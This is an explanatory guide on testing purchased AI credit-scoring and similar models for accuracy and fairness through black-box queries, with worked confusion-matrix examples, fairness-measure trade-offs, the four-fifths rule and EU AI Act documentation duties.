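# Testing bought-in AI models for fairness and accuracy without access to their internals

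## What an organisation can and cannot see in a model it buys

Black-box testing means judging an AI model by its behaviour alone. The tester sends the model inputs, records the outputs and compares them with known facts, without seeing the model's code or training data. Organisations that buy their models often have no other way to check them. Banks, insurers, employers and public bodies use bought-in models to help decide who gets a loan, an insurance policy or a job interview. Before relying on such a model, they need to know how often it is right and whether its mistakes affect some groups of people more than others.

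UK financial firms often use AI systems built by outside companies, especially where the stakes are highest. In *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run jointly by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, outside companies supplied 39% of the AI systems that firms reported and 53% of those that firms rated as highly material to their business, according to Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026). Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of their third-party systems, compared with 77% for systems built in-house, and 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and on contracts. Of the 196 firms that took part, 105 completed the survey in full, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), so the percentages may not hold for the whole industry.

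### How a model arrives, and who answers for it

Some models come inside a finished product. An employer might buy recruitment software that ranks candidates, and its staff would see the ranking but may not see a score. Other suppliers keep the model on their own computers and sell a scoring service. The buyer's system sends an applicant's details over the internet through an application programming interface (API, a fixed format in which one program sends requests to another) and gets back a score. The buyer then chooses the cut-off score at which an applicant passes. With a general language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, the buyer writes the instructions, attaches its own documents and decides how to use the text that comes back. The buyer therefore builds part of the finished tool itself, using a model that belongs to someone else.

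Here, "supplier" means the outside organisation that sells or serves the model. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, divides the roles differently. *Article 3*, as published online by the European Commission, defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. It defines a deployer as an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority.

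When a lender buys a ready-made credit score, the supplier is normally the provider and the lender is the deployer. There are two common exceptions. If the lender buys through a reseller, the supplier and the provider are different companies. If the lender builds a credit-assessment tool on a general language model and uses it under its own name, the lender becomes the tool's provider as well as its deployer, because the Act counts a system supplied for the organisation's own use as "put into service". The Act gives providers of high-risk systems, which include credit scoring, a much longer list of duties than it gives deployers.

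### Black-box access and what it leaves out

A tester with black-box access to a model can only send it inputs, called queries, and see its outputs. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) contrasts this with white-box access, which lets the tester inspect the model's weights (the numbers, fixed in training, that turn an input into an output) and its intermediate computations. The paper uses "outside-the-box" access to mean access to material around the model: code, documentation, data and the developer's internal test results.

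A lender with black-box access to a credit model can see what score the model gives an applicant. The training data would show whether the people the model learned from resemble the lender's own customers. The code might show what the system does when an applicant leaves the income field empty. With the weights, an analyst could trace how a postcode affects the score. Without the data, code or weights, the lender has to infer the answers from queries, and it will never get some of them.

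Writers define black-box and grey-box access differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) classes a company that deploys a third-party model as a "grey-box" investigator, because it has the logs, prompts and configuration of its own system but not the model's weights or training data. That description fits an organisation building on a language model better than one that buys only a score. Tools described as black-box can also require data that a buyer cannot get. Aggarwal, Shaikh and colleagues (2021), in *Testing Framework for Black-box AI Models*, described an IBM tool that tests accuracy, fairness and robustness through a model's API. Its users also had to upload the model's training data, which the tool needs to generate realistic test cases and which a supplier may well refuse to provide.

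A buyer who sees only a model's outputs loses little when measuring a gap between groups. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers whose average predictions differed between two groups by varying amounts. They then trained further neural networks to estimate each gap from a limited number of queries, with and without access to the classifier's inner layers. When the estimating networks were at least moderate in size, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the gap runs from 0 to 1, while access to the inner layers cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a difference between two averages of outputs, so the outputs already contain the necessary information, and the number of queries limits how accurate the estimate can be. These were toy models with five input features, so the exact figures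 will not carry over to a commercial credit score, but the reasoning should.

A tester who sees only a model's outputs may not be able to tell if the supplier is cheating. In a second experiment, Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer who sometimes reported the model's answer to a different input from the one the tester sent. A detector that saw only yes-or-no outputs did no better than chance, however many queries it had. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for audits of the leading AI companies, similarly concludes that short audits through an API can expose obvious faults but cannot detect intentional concealment, and that the auditors take the company's statements "largely at face value".

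Neither limit excuses a buyer from testing. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and two other US banking regulators issued in April 2026, accepts that a bank may never receive a vendor's code, data or methodology. But it still treats validation of the vendor's model, by the bank's own staff or by outsiders, as an important part of managing the risk. The guidance is not binding and does not cover generative AI.

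### A lender and 4,000 past borrowers

A hypothetical lender is considering buying a credit-scoring model as an online service. It has records of 4,000 past borrowers, including whether each one repaid. It sends the model each borrower's details as they were at the time of application, applies its planned cut-off to the score, and records whether the result would have been an approval. Of the borrowers, 3,000 belong to group A and 1,000 to group B. The groups might be men and women, or people born in the country and people born abroad.

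| | Repaid, model approves (true positives) | Repaid, model refuses (false negatives) | Defaulted, model approves (false positives) | Defaulted, model refuses (true negatives) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 2,040 | 360 | 180 | 420 | 3,000 |
| Group B | 525 | 175 | 75 | 225 | 1,000 |
| Both groups | 2,565 | 535 | 255 | 645 | 4,000 |

"Positive" means the favourable output, here an approval, and "true" means that the person merited it. A true positive is therefore a borrower who repaid and whom the model approves, and a false positive is one who defaulted and whom the model approves all the same. The rates put these counts in proportion:

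- True positive rate = approved borrowers who repaid ÷ all borrowers who repaid. For group A this is 2,040 ÷ 2,400 = 85%, and for group B 525 ÷ 700 = 75%.
- False positive rate = approved borrowers who defaulted ÷ all borrowers who defaulted. For group A this is 180 ÷ 600 = 30%, and for group B 75 ÷ 300 = 25%.

So a member of group B who would repay has a one-in-four chance of refusal, against about one in seven for such a member of group A. Whether that difference is acceptable depends on the fairness measure the lender adopts. Many credit analysts use "positive" for a default, the event they want to predict, so a true positive in their reports is a borrower whose default the model correctly predicted. The lender should check how its supplier uses the term before comparing any figures.

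### Why the supplier's own figures may not hold

Suppose the supplier's brochure promises a true positive rate of 85%. The figure may be perfectly honest and still wrong for this lender.

First, the supplier tested the model on other people. If everyone in its test resembled group A, it would have found a rate of 85%. Across the lender's two groups together the rate is 2,565 ÷ 3,100, or about 83%, and it would drop to 80% if half of the creditworthy applicants came from group B. Only the mix of applicants differs between these cases, not how the model treats each group. More seriously, a model that learned from homeowners with long credit histories may also make new kinds of errors on young tenants who have none. The International Actuarial Association's *Testing of Artificial Intelligence Models or Systems* (2025) therefore recommends test data that represent the population the system will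 serve in demographic make-up, geography and time period.

A model's error rates depend on the cut-off as well as on the people it scores, and the counts in the table apply to only one cut-off. If the lender raises it, the model approves fewer applicants, and both rates fall or stay the same in each group, though not necessarily by the same amount. If a higher cut-off left 1,920 good borrowers approved in group A and 455 in group B, the true positive rates would be 80% and 65%, and the gap would widen from 10 percentage points to 15. Suppliers often avoid specifying a cut-off by quoting the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen good borrower scores higher than a randomly chosen defaulter. The AUC covers all cut-offs at once, so the lender can't work out from it the error rates at the cut-off it will use.

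A supplier measures the model's output, but the lender's loan officers make the final decision on each applicant after seeing it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, studied this step with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose between applicants in 12 pairs, either unaided or with advice from one of two models: a "generic" model that used gender and nationality, or a "fair" model that did not. The professionals followed both models equally often, so their oversight did not stop the generic model's discrimination. The fair model reduced gender bias in the final choices but left nationality bias in place, because people overrode its advice to suit their own preferences.

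That was an online experiment with a few euros at stake, and evidence from real decisions is mixed. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites a study of child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between Black and white children in the rate of cases taken up for investigation, and that staff judgement narrowed it to 9%. It also cites work on pretrial detention in which judges' discretion widened racial disparities. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, staff who saw the algorithm's score produced smaller disparities than staff who didn't, and smaller than the algorithm would have produced alone, though the researchers had to infer the last comparison. A lender therefore cannot predict whether its officers' discretion will narrow or widen disparities. If they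 may override the score, the lender has to measure their final decisions as well as the model's outputs.

A buyer may also use a model differently from how the supplier intended. If the supplier tested a score as one piece of information for an underwriter, but the lender uses it to refuse people automatically, it is in effect a different product. The International Actuarial Association expects the standard of testing to differ between these two uses. The AI Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The lender should compare that text with its own plan before it runs any queries.

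### The order of the work

The lender first decides which measures of accuracy and fairness it will use, what values it requires and how much deviation it will tolerate. It does this before seeing any results, since someone who already knows the scores can pick a measure on which the model does well. Next it asks the supplier for documents and negotiates access, including permission to run enough queries. It can settle the test data only after this, because the documents show which inputs the model needs and which people the supplier has already tested it on.

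Next, the lender compiles counts like those in the table and estimates how far chance could have moved them. It then runs paired tests, changing one feature of an application, such as the applicant's sex, and checking whether the output changes. These tests can catch unequal treatment of individuals that group averages conceal. After that, the lender works out explanations for single decisions, because refused applicants may ask for them and its own staff need them to override the score sensibly.

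All these results concern the model that answered the queries, so the lender also has to check that the supplier is serving the same model to the lender's live system, and repeat the check after purchase. The lender then compares the results with the targets, decides whether to use the model and on what conditions, and keeps the records that EU law requires.

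## Setting the accuracy and fairness targets

A lender can make a policy such as "the model must be fair" testable by turning it into targets. Each target specifies a measure, a required value, the groups it covers, and a tolerance, which is how far a result may miss the required value and still pass. The International Actuarial Association puts this step first and recommends that testers document their objectives, because these guide all later testing.

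Suppose the lender settles on three targets, all of them at its planned cut-off:

| Measure | Required value | Tolerance | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | At least 80% | None | All borrowers together |
| Impact ratio (group B's approval rate ÷ group A's) | At least 0.80 | None | A and B |
| Gap in true positive rates | 0 | 5 percentage points | A and B |

The lender should also state whether only the measured figure has to meet the target, or the whole confidence interval around it (the range of values that are plausible given random variation). It also has to choose the groups carefully. If it compares men with women and, separately, people born in the country with people born abroad, it may miss a problem that affects only women born abroad.

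In this example, the lender's credit committee is responsible for setting the targets, after hearing from its lawyers and the analysts who will run the test. The analysts advise but don't decide, because accepting a wider gap between groups in exchange for fewer defaults moves losses from the lender to the applicants it refuses, and skill in statistics doesn't qualify anyone to make that trade-off. The supplier has no vote because it wants the sale. If the committee changes a target after seeing results, it records the old value, the new value and its reason.

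### Accuracy

Overall accuracy is the number of correct outputs divided by the number of cases. The model correctly approved 2,565 of the lender's past borrowers and correctly refused 645, so its overall accuracy is 3,210 ÷ 4,000, or 80.25%. Accuracy is 82% in group A and 75% in group B.

That meets the target, but the target is weak. Of the 4,000 borrowers, 3,100 repaid, so a lender that approved everyone would be right 77.5% of the time. The model improves on that by less than three percentage points. Whenever one outcome is much more common than the other, the lender should work out this baseline before setting an accuracy target.

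Overall accuracy also counts every error equally, and a lender's errors do not cost the same. A better measure multiplies each kind of error by its cost:

- Average cost per case = (false positives × cost of each + false negatives × cost of each) ÷ all cases

If a default costs the lender €5,000 and refusing a good borrower costs it €1,000 in lost profit, the model's 255 false positives (borrowers it approved who defaulted) and 535 false negatives (good borrowers it refused) cost €1.81 million, or about €450 per case. On this measure the model is clearly worth having, because approving everybody would cost €4.5 million and refusing everybody would cost €3.1 million.

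The answer depends on the ratio between the two costs. If a default cost more than about ten times as much as a lost customer, refusing everybody would be cheaper than using the model at this cut-off. Such ratios can be hard to estimate. For scores that predict reoffending, *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that missing a future offender costs from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much as wrongly labelling someone high-risk. The lender can take its own figures from its loss records, but it should fix them in advance and check that its conclusion holds over a plausible range. It should also consider costs to borrowers, which the formula ignores unless the lender adds them. A good borrower who is turned away may end up with a more expensive loan elsewhere.

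If the lender uses the score to set interest rates or reserves, it also needs the model to be calibrated, so that predicted risks match observed default rates. If the model assigns 500 borrowers a 10% risk of default, about 50 should default. If 75 do, the lender will charge this group too little, even if the model ranks borrowers in the right order. A calibration target might require the observed default rate in each of ten score bands to fall within two percentage points of the predicted rate. If the score is given in points, as many credit scores are, the lender needs the supplier's table for converting points into probabilities.

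The lender should also compare the model with the process it would replace. This is difficult because the 4,000 records all describe people whom the current process approved. The lender can still score these people with the old scorecard, set its cut-off so that it approves as many of them as the new model does (2,820), and count the defaulters among those approved. The new model approves 255 defaulters, or 9.0% of its approvals. If the old scorecard approved 310, or 11.0%, the new model would be better. This comparison somewhat favours the new model, because it leaves out the applicants whom the old scorecard ranked lowest and screened out.

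US lenders looking for a less discriminatory alternative to a model they already use have to decide how much accuracy they would give up for a smaller gap between groups. *Algorithmic UDAP (2025)* found that few apply rigid rules, but that three tolerances recur. Some accept an alternative that comes within one or two percentage points of the current model on the chosen business measure. Others accept one whose performance falls within the confidence interval of the current model's performance, or one that is less accurate than the current model but still beats an earlier version. A lender that includes one of these tolerances in its targets can use it to decide whether to accept a second supplier's model with slightly higher losses and a much smaller gap.

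### Measures of fairness

The selection rate is the share of a group that the model approves. Here, the model approves 2,220 of 3,000 people in group A (74%) and 600 of 1,000 in group B (60%). The common fairness measures compare this or another rate across groups.

| Measure | Formula | Lender's result |
|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate gap | Selection rate of A − selection rate of B | 74% − 60% = 14 points |
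| Impact ratio | Selection rate of B ÷ selection rate of A, the higher of the two | 60% ÷ 74% = 0.81 |
| True-positive-rate gap | True positive rate of A − true positive rate of B | 85% − 75% = 10 points |
| False-positive-rate gap | False positive rate of A − false positive rate of B | 30% − 25% = 5 points |
| Calibration within groups | At each predicted probability *s* of repaying, a share *s* repays in A and in B | Needs the scores |
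| AUC gap | AUC of A − AUC of B | Needs the scores |

Reports use different names and signs for the same metrics. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), for example, uses "disparate impact ratio" for the impact ratio and "equal opportunity difference" for the gap in true positive rates. It subtracts the advantaged group's rate from the disadvantaged group's, so the lender's 10-point gap would appear as −0.10.

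The selection-rate gap and the impact ratio compare how often each group gets the benefit, whatever the records show about merit. People who defend these measures often distrust the records, because if group B had worse loan terms in the past, it will have defaulted more often, and a measure that relies on those defaults carries the old disadvantage forward. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates well suited to employment and admissions, but hard to justify for predicting reoffending. The case for them in lending is mixed, since a loan does little good to someone who cannot repay it. A practical advantage of both measures is that they need no outcomes, so the lender can calculate them across all applicants, including those it refuses.

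A gap in true positive rates means that people who merit the favourable output are less likely to get it in one group than in the other. This was the complaint in the best-known dispute about algorithmic fairness, which concerned COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. As Chouldechova recounts, journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Papers on COMPAS call this a gap in false positive rates because they count "high risk" as the positive result. In the lender's terms, where the favourable output is the positive result, it is a gap in true positive rates.

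The lender's false positive rates are 30% for group A and 25% for group B, so the model approves a slightly larger share of group A's applicants who would not repay. Whether that favours group A is debatable, because an unaffordable loan also harms the borrower. ProPublica objected to differences in both false positive and false negative rates. Requiring both rates to match across groups is called error rate balance, or equalised odds.

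*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness, where a false positive is a person wrongly predicted to reoffend. It points out that reoffending rates differ far more between men and women than between any racial groups. Anyone who demands equal error rates by race therefore has to say whether they would also demand them by sex.

Calibration within groups requires a score to mean the same thing whoever receives it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) argue in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that, without it, a decision-maker has an incentive to treat two people with the same score differently because of their group. A model can be well calibrated overall but not within groups. Suppose that 500 borrowers have a predicted default risk of 10%, and that 36 of the 400 in group A and 14 of the 100 in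 group B default. The overall default rate is 10%, but the rates are 9% in group A and 14% in group B. Chouldechova uses a looser definition, which requires only that each score correspond to the same observed rate in both groups, whatever that rate is, so a lender can check it on a points scale.

Researchers who defended COMPAS showed that it was well calibrated for black and white defendants. Northpointe, the company that developed it, relied on a related measure called predictive parity, which requires that among people who get the same output, the outcome is equally common in each group. For the lender, this means comparing the share of approved borrowers who repay, which is 2,040 ÷ 2,220, or 91.9%, in group A and 525 ÷ 600, or 87.5%, in group B. Because approved borrowers from group B default more often, a critic could accuse the lender of being too lenient with that group, while another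 critic could use the true positive rates from the same table to accuse it of being too strict.

The AUC gap shows whether the model distinguishes good borrowers from defaulters equally well in each group. Suppose a group has three good borrowers and two defaulters, which makes six possible pairs of one good borrower and one defaulter. If the good borrower has the higher score in five of those pairs, the group's AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. The measure compares people only with members of their own group, so it can miss large differences between groups. If the supplier subtracted 50 points from everyone in group B, neither group's AUC would change, but the lender would refuse far more people in group B. A small AUC gap therefore does not show that the model treats the groups alike, though a large one suggests that the model lacks useful information about one of them.

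The lender's model meets its targets for accuracy (80.25% against a minimum of 80%) and impact ratio (0.81 against a minimum of 0.80). It misses its target for true positive rates, which differ by 10 points between the groups when the limit is 5. To meet that target, it would have had to approve at least 560 of group B's 700 good borrowers, but it approved 525. Both passes are narrow, since nine fewer approvals in group B would have pushed the impact ratio below 0.80, and eleven more errors overall would have pushed accuracy below 80%.

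### Why the measures cannot all be equal

When the groups repay at different rates, it is arithmetically impossible for almost any real model to achieve equality on every measure.

In this example, groups C and D each have 20 applicants. In group C, 16 would repay and 4 would default. In group D, 8 would repay and 12 would default. The first two columns below show a model with the same error rates in both groups. The third shows what would have to change in group D for its approved borrowers to repay as often as group C's.

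| | Group C | Group D, same error rates as C | Group D, same repayment among approved as C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good borrowers approved | 12 of 16 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Defaulters approved | 2 of 4 | 6 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| True positive rate | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| False positive rate | 50% | 50% | 8% |
| Share of approved who repay | 86% | 50% | 86% |
| Selection rate | 70% | 60% | 35% |

With equal error rates, an approved member of group C is much more likely to repay than an approved member of group D, because group D contains more defaulters. Raising the repayment rate among approved members of group D to 86% means approving one defaulter from that group instead of six. The false positive rates are then 50% for group C and 8% for group D. The groups' selection rates differ in both cases.

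The general rule is an equation that Chouldechova gives in a slightly different form:

- (approved who repay ÷ approved who default) = (all who repay ÷ all who default) × (true positive rate ÷ false positive rate)

The lender's group A has 4 × (85% ÷ 30%), or 11.3, good loans for each bad one, and group B has 2.33 × (75% ÷ 25%), or 7. If two groups have the same true and false positive rates, the last term is the same for both, so the left-hand side can match only if the groups repay at the same rate or the model approves no defaulters. In the COMPAS data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a score with predictive parity was bound to have unequal error rates.

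Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for the scores themselves, before anyone applies a cut-off. They considered three conditions: calibration within groups, the same average score in both groups for people who have the predicted characteristic, and the same average score in both groups for people who don't. Groups C and D show why these conflict. Let the score be the predicted probability of repaying, let *x* be the average score of people who repay, and let *y* be the average score of people who default. With calibration, a group's average score equals its repayment rate, so:

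- Group C: 0.8*x* + 0.2*y* = 0.8, which gives *y* = 4(1 − *x*)
- Group D: 0.4*x* + 0.6*y* = 0.4, which gives *y* = ⅔(1 − *x*)

Both equations hold only if *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, which means that the model gives every good borrower a score of 100% and every defaulter a score of zero. So the three conditions are compatible only if the groups have equal repayment rates or the model predicts perfectly. According to *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017), neither occurs in practice "except in highly stylized examples". Going back to human judgement doesn't help, because the theorem applies to any method of assigning scores, including scoring by a panel of loan officers.

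Some researchers reply that practitioners don't need exact equality. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and Drushchak, 2023) showed that slightly relaxing the requirements lets many models satisfy seemingly incompatible criteria. For example, suppose the lender had another model that treated group A as before, but approved 595 of group B's 700 good borrowers and 81 of its 300 defaulters. The true positive rate would be 85% for both groups, and the false positive rate would be 30% for A and 27% for B. Of the approved borrowers, 92% in A and 88% in B would repay. Every gap is under five points, even though the groups' overall repayment rates differ by ten.

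Kleinberg and colleagues had already shown that even approximate fairness requires the groups' repayment rates to be close to each other or the model to be close to perfect, and increasingly so as the permitted gaps shrink. The two results are consistent, and which one matters to the lender depends on the size of the tolerance. Here it is arithmetically possible to meet a five-point tolerance on several measures at once, but not a tolerance of zero. Such a model may not be on sale, however, since it would have to separate good borrowers from bad ones in group B better than the present model does.

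Another response is to decide that one of the conflicting measures matters more, or that one does not measure fairness at all, as *Fairness in machine learning* argues about false positive rates. This seems the sounder starting point for a buyer. The lender has chosen the true-positive-rate gap because it worries most about turning away people who would have repaid. It should write that reason down and report the other measures without setting pass marks for them. Even with more pass marks, the lender could not certify the model as fair. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist of criteria can do this, because groups can still differ in ways that none of the criteria measure.

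### Where the numbers come from

The lender took its 0.80 from US employment law. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the federal law against discrimination at work, and three other federal bodies adopted guidelines on hiring tests. Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate (EEOC, 2024).

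*Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) notes that the EEOC itself has described the rule as "merely a rule of thumb". A difference smaller than the rule's threshold can still count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer has discouraged one group from applying. A larger difference may not count if it rests on small numbers, or if a recruitment drive has made the pool of applicants unusual. Even where there is adverse impact, the employer can defend the test by showing that it predicts job performance. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) counts a result as adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.8 and the difference is statistically significant, and it checks individual job positions as well as the total.

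Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, criticise computer scientists for taking this number out of its legal setting and building it into fairness software as a general test. A lender has particular reason for caution because, according to *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022), the 80% rule is used in employment cases, while US credit cases have a precedent for using the standardised mean difference. This is the difference between two groups' average outcomes divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely outcomes vary. For the lender's approvals it is 0.14 ÷ 0.456, or about 0.31.

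Ratios can also mislead when selection rates are very high or very low. If a lender approves 99% of one group and 80% of another, the impact ratio is 0.81 and passes, though the lender refuses the second group twenty times as often. If an employer hires 3% of one group and 2% of another, the ratio is 0.67 and fails, though the gap is one percentage point. Reporting the percentage-point gap next to the ratio guards against both mistakes.

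The four-fifths rule's official standing in the United States has weakened sharply in 2026. In June the Justice Department advised the EEOC that its guidelines were unconstitutional. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that liability for unequal results alone, whatever the employer's likely intent, pushes employers to consider race to avoid being sued. The opinion acknowledges that the guidelines remain in effect and does not discuss the four-fifths figure. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported that the EEOC projected a final decision to withdraw the guidelines in November 2026, taking effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review.

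Withdrawing the guidelines would not change Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, under which private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate impact claims. In credit, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its main anti-discrimination regulation, effective 21 July 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether the courts will agree with the Bureau's reading of the law.

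New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 uses the same ratio but sets no threshold that a tool must reach. Employers that use automated hiring tools must have an independent auditor calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Using the median instead of the actual cut-off can change the ratio a great deal. If 1,620 of the lender's 3,000 borrowers in group A and 380 of the 1,000 in group B scored above the median, the rates would be 54% and 38% and the ratio would be 0.70, compared with 0.81 at the lender's actual cut-off.

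EU law on indirect discrimination sets no numerical threshold. It applies when an apparently neutral criterion puts people of one sex or ethnic origin, for example, at a particular disadvantage. The organisation then has to show that the criterion serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Courts judge the size of the disadvantage case by case. In its Seymour-Smith judgment of 1999, the Court of Justice considered a UK employment rule that 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women satisfied, a ratio of 0.89. The court said this difference did not appear considerable, but that a smaller one could be evidence of discrimination if it persisted over a long period. A European lender therefore cannot treat an impact ratio of 0.81 as a defence. It needs evidence that the score predicts repayment and that a less harmful method would not predict it as well.

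The AI Act does not set a numerical target either. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias and take steps against it, but leaves much of the technical detail to standards bodies, as Davis and Schmidt (2025) explain in *Standardised bias*. They doubt that those bodies can easily fill the gap, because what counts as bias depends heavily on context. A standard may therefore be too vague to guide anyone or too prescriptive to fit the variety of systems in use.

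The relevant European standard, prEN 18283, is still a draft. Its scope, published on the German standards institute's project page *Artificial Intelligence* (DIN, 2026), covers concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias in data and in algorithm design. The scope mentions no numerical threshold, but it includes bias that the provider and the deployer do not want "according to their specification of the AI system", which leaves room for organisations to set their own limits. The lender's five-point limit on the true-positive-rate gap is one such limit. No law requires this figure, so the credit committee has to be able to explain why it chose five points and not three or ten.

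## What to obtain from the supplier: documents and access

Before the lender can test the model against its targets, it needs the supplier's documents on how the model was built and tested, and enough access to run its own tests. EU law will soon require suppliers of high-risk systems to write most of these documents, but not to show all of them to customers. The law leaves access largely to negotiation.

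### Which systems are high-risk, and from when

The European Commission's text of *Article 6* gives two ways for an AI system to count as high-risk. The first applies if the system is a product regulated under EU safety legislation, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the product requires third-party assessment before sale. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, narrowed this category. A component that serves only convenience, efficiency or quality control does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

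The second way is to serve one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act. These include recruitment, admission to education, eligibility for public benefits and credit scoring, according to *Annex III*, a summary of the list by the software company INNOQ. A provider can claim an exemption for a listed system by arguing that it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a later assessment. The exemption doesn't cover any system that profiles people, which means automatically processing their personal data to evaluate them. Credit scoring does this, so the lender's supplier can't use the exemption. A provider that relies on the exemption has to write down its reasoning before the system goes on sale, and an employer that is offered an "exempt" recruitment tool should ask to read that reasoning.

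*Essential Services*, a page of the Commission's AI Act help desk, gives examples of which credit systems are high-risk. The high-risk category includes a system that turns a person's income and payment behaviour into a score to support decisions on consumer loans or mortgages. It excludes systems that only value collateral, handle complaints or monitor existing loans for the bank's internal risk control. The lender could therefore buy three products from one supplier, only one of which is high-risk.

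In another of the Commission's examples, a credit agency runs a scoring system and passes the scores to a company that decides on loans. The system is still high-risk, but the Commission describes the agency as its deployer. A supplier that runs its model on its own computers could cite this example to argue that the lender only receives scores and is not a deployer. If that argument succeeded, the lender would have no claim to the information that the Act reserves for deployers. The lender can avoid the argument by having the contract name it as the deployer.

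The Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May, more than three months after the Act's deadline. They are not binding. According to *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for Annex III uses on 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready, so the amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027. For regulated products, it postponed them to 2 August 2028. A lender that signs a contract in early 2027 therefore has no right under these rules to any document from its supplier.

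Some suppliers will be exempt for longer. Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system that is already on the market when the rules start comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the regulation's preamble, a supplier that has lawfully sold a single unit before that date may keep selling the same type and model, with no further obligations, as long as the design stays the same. A credit score launched in 2026 could therefore be sold to new lenders in 2030 without the documentation that a newer competitor must have. The exemption applies to "operators", a term that includes deployers, so the lender's own duties for that system would not apply either. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

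The regulation leaves open whether retraining a model on newer data significantly changes its design. It also refers to "units", a word that suits machines better than online services. The lender should ask when the system first went on sale and what changes the supplier would consider significant. Since the answers may be open to dispute, it is safer to require the necessary documents in the contract than to rely on the Act.

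### The provider's technical documentation

The European Commission's text of *Article 11* requires the provider to draw up the technical documentation before the system goes on sale and to keep it up to date. The documentation is meant to show authorities that the system complies with the Act. The Commission's text of *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents, which the 2026 amendment left unchanged. Many items concern hardware, cybersecurity and the user interface, but several would help a buyer plan its tests.

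The file begins with the system's intended purpose, its version, and how that version relates to earlier ones. The version matters because test results for version 3 may not hold for version 4. The provider then explains the system's general logic, what the system optimises for, and what the provider assumed about the people customers will use it on.

Where relevant, the provider also describes where the training data came from and how it selected, labelled and cleaned them. In credit scoring, labelling includes defining default. If the supplier counts a borrower as a defaulter after 90 days of missed payments and the lender does so after 60, they will calculate different error rates for the same model and the same people.

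The part of Annex IV most useful to a tester covers the provider's own tests. It requires the provider to document its test procedures, the main characteristics of the data used, and the metrics for accuracy, robustness and "potentially discriminatory impacts". The provider must also include its test logs and all its test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. The signature identifies someone an authority can question, though it doesn't guarantee that the result is correct. The date shows whether the test came before or after the latest change to the model.

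The AI Act distinguishes "validation data" from "testing data". According to the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, developers use validation data to evaluate and tune a trained model, and testing data to evaluate it independently before sale. A model often looks better on the data used to tune it than on new cases, so a buyer should ask for the figures from the testing data. Banks use "validation" more broadly, to mean the whole job of checking that a model is fit for use, so a lender and its supplier can easily misunderstand each other.

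The provider also has to give the expected overall accuracy and the "degrees of accuracy" for specific groups. These figures are not enough for the lender, because accuracy can be equal in two groups while the true positive rates differ widely. In the lender's own data, the model classifies 82% of group A correctly. Suppose another model gave the same results for group A but, in group B, correctly approved 525 of the 700 good borrowers and correctly refused 295 of the 300 defaulters. It would classify 820 of the 1,000 people in group B correctly, which is also 82%. Its true positive rates would still be 85% for group A and 75% for group B, so it would miss the lender's target by as much as the present model does. The lender should therefore ask for the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives in each group, from which it can calculate any error rate.

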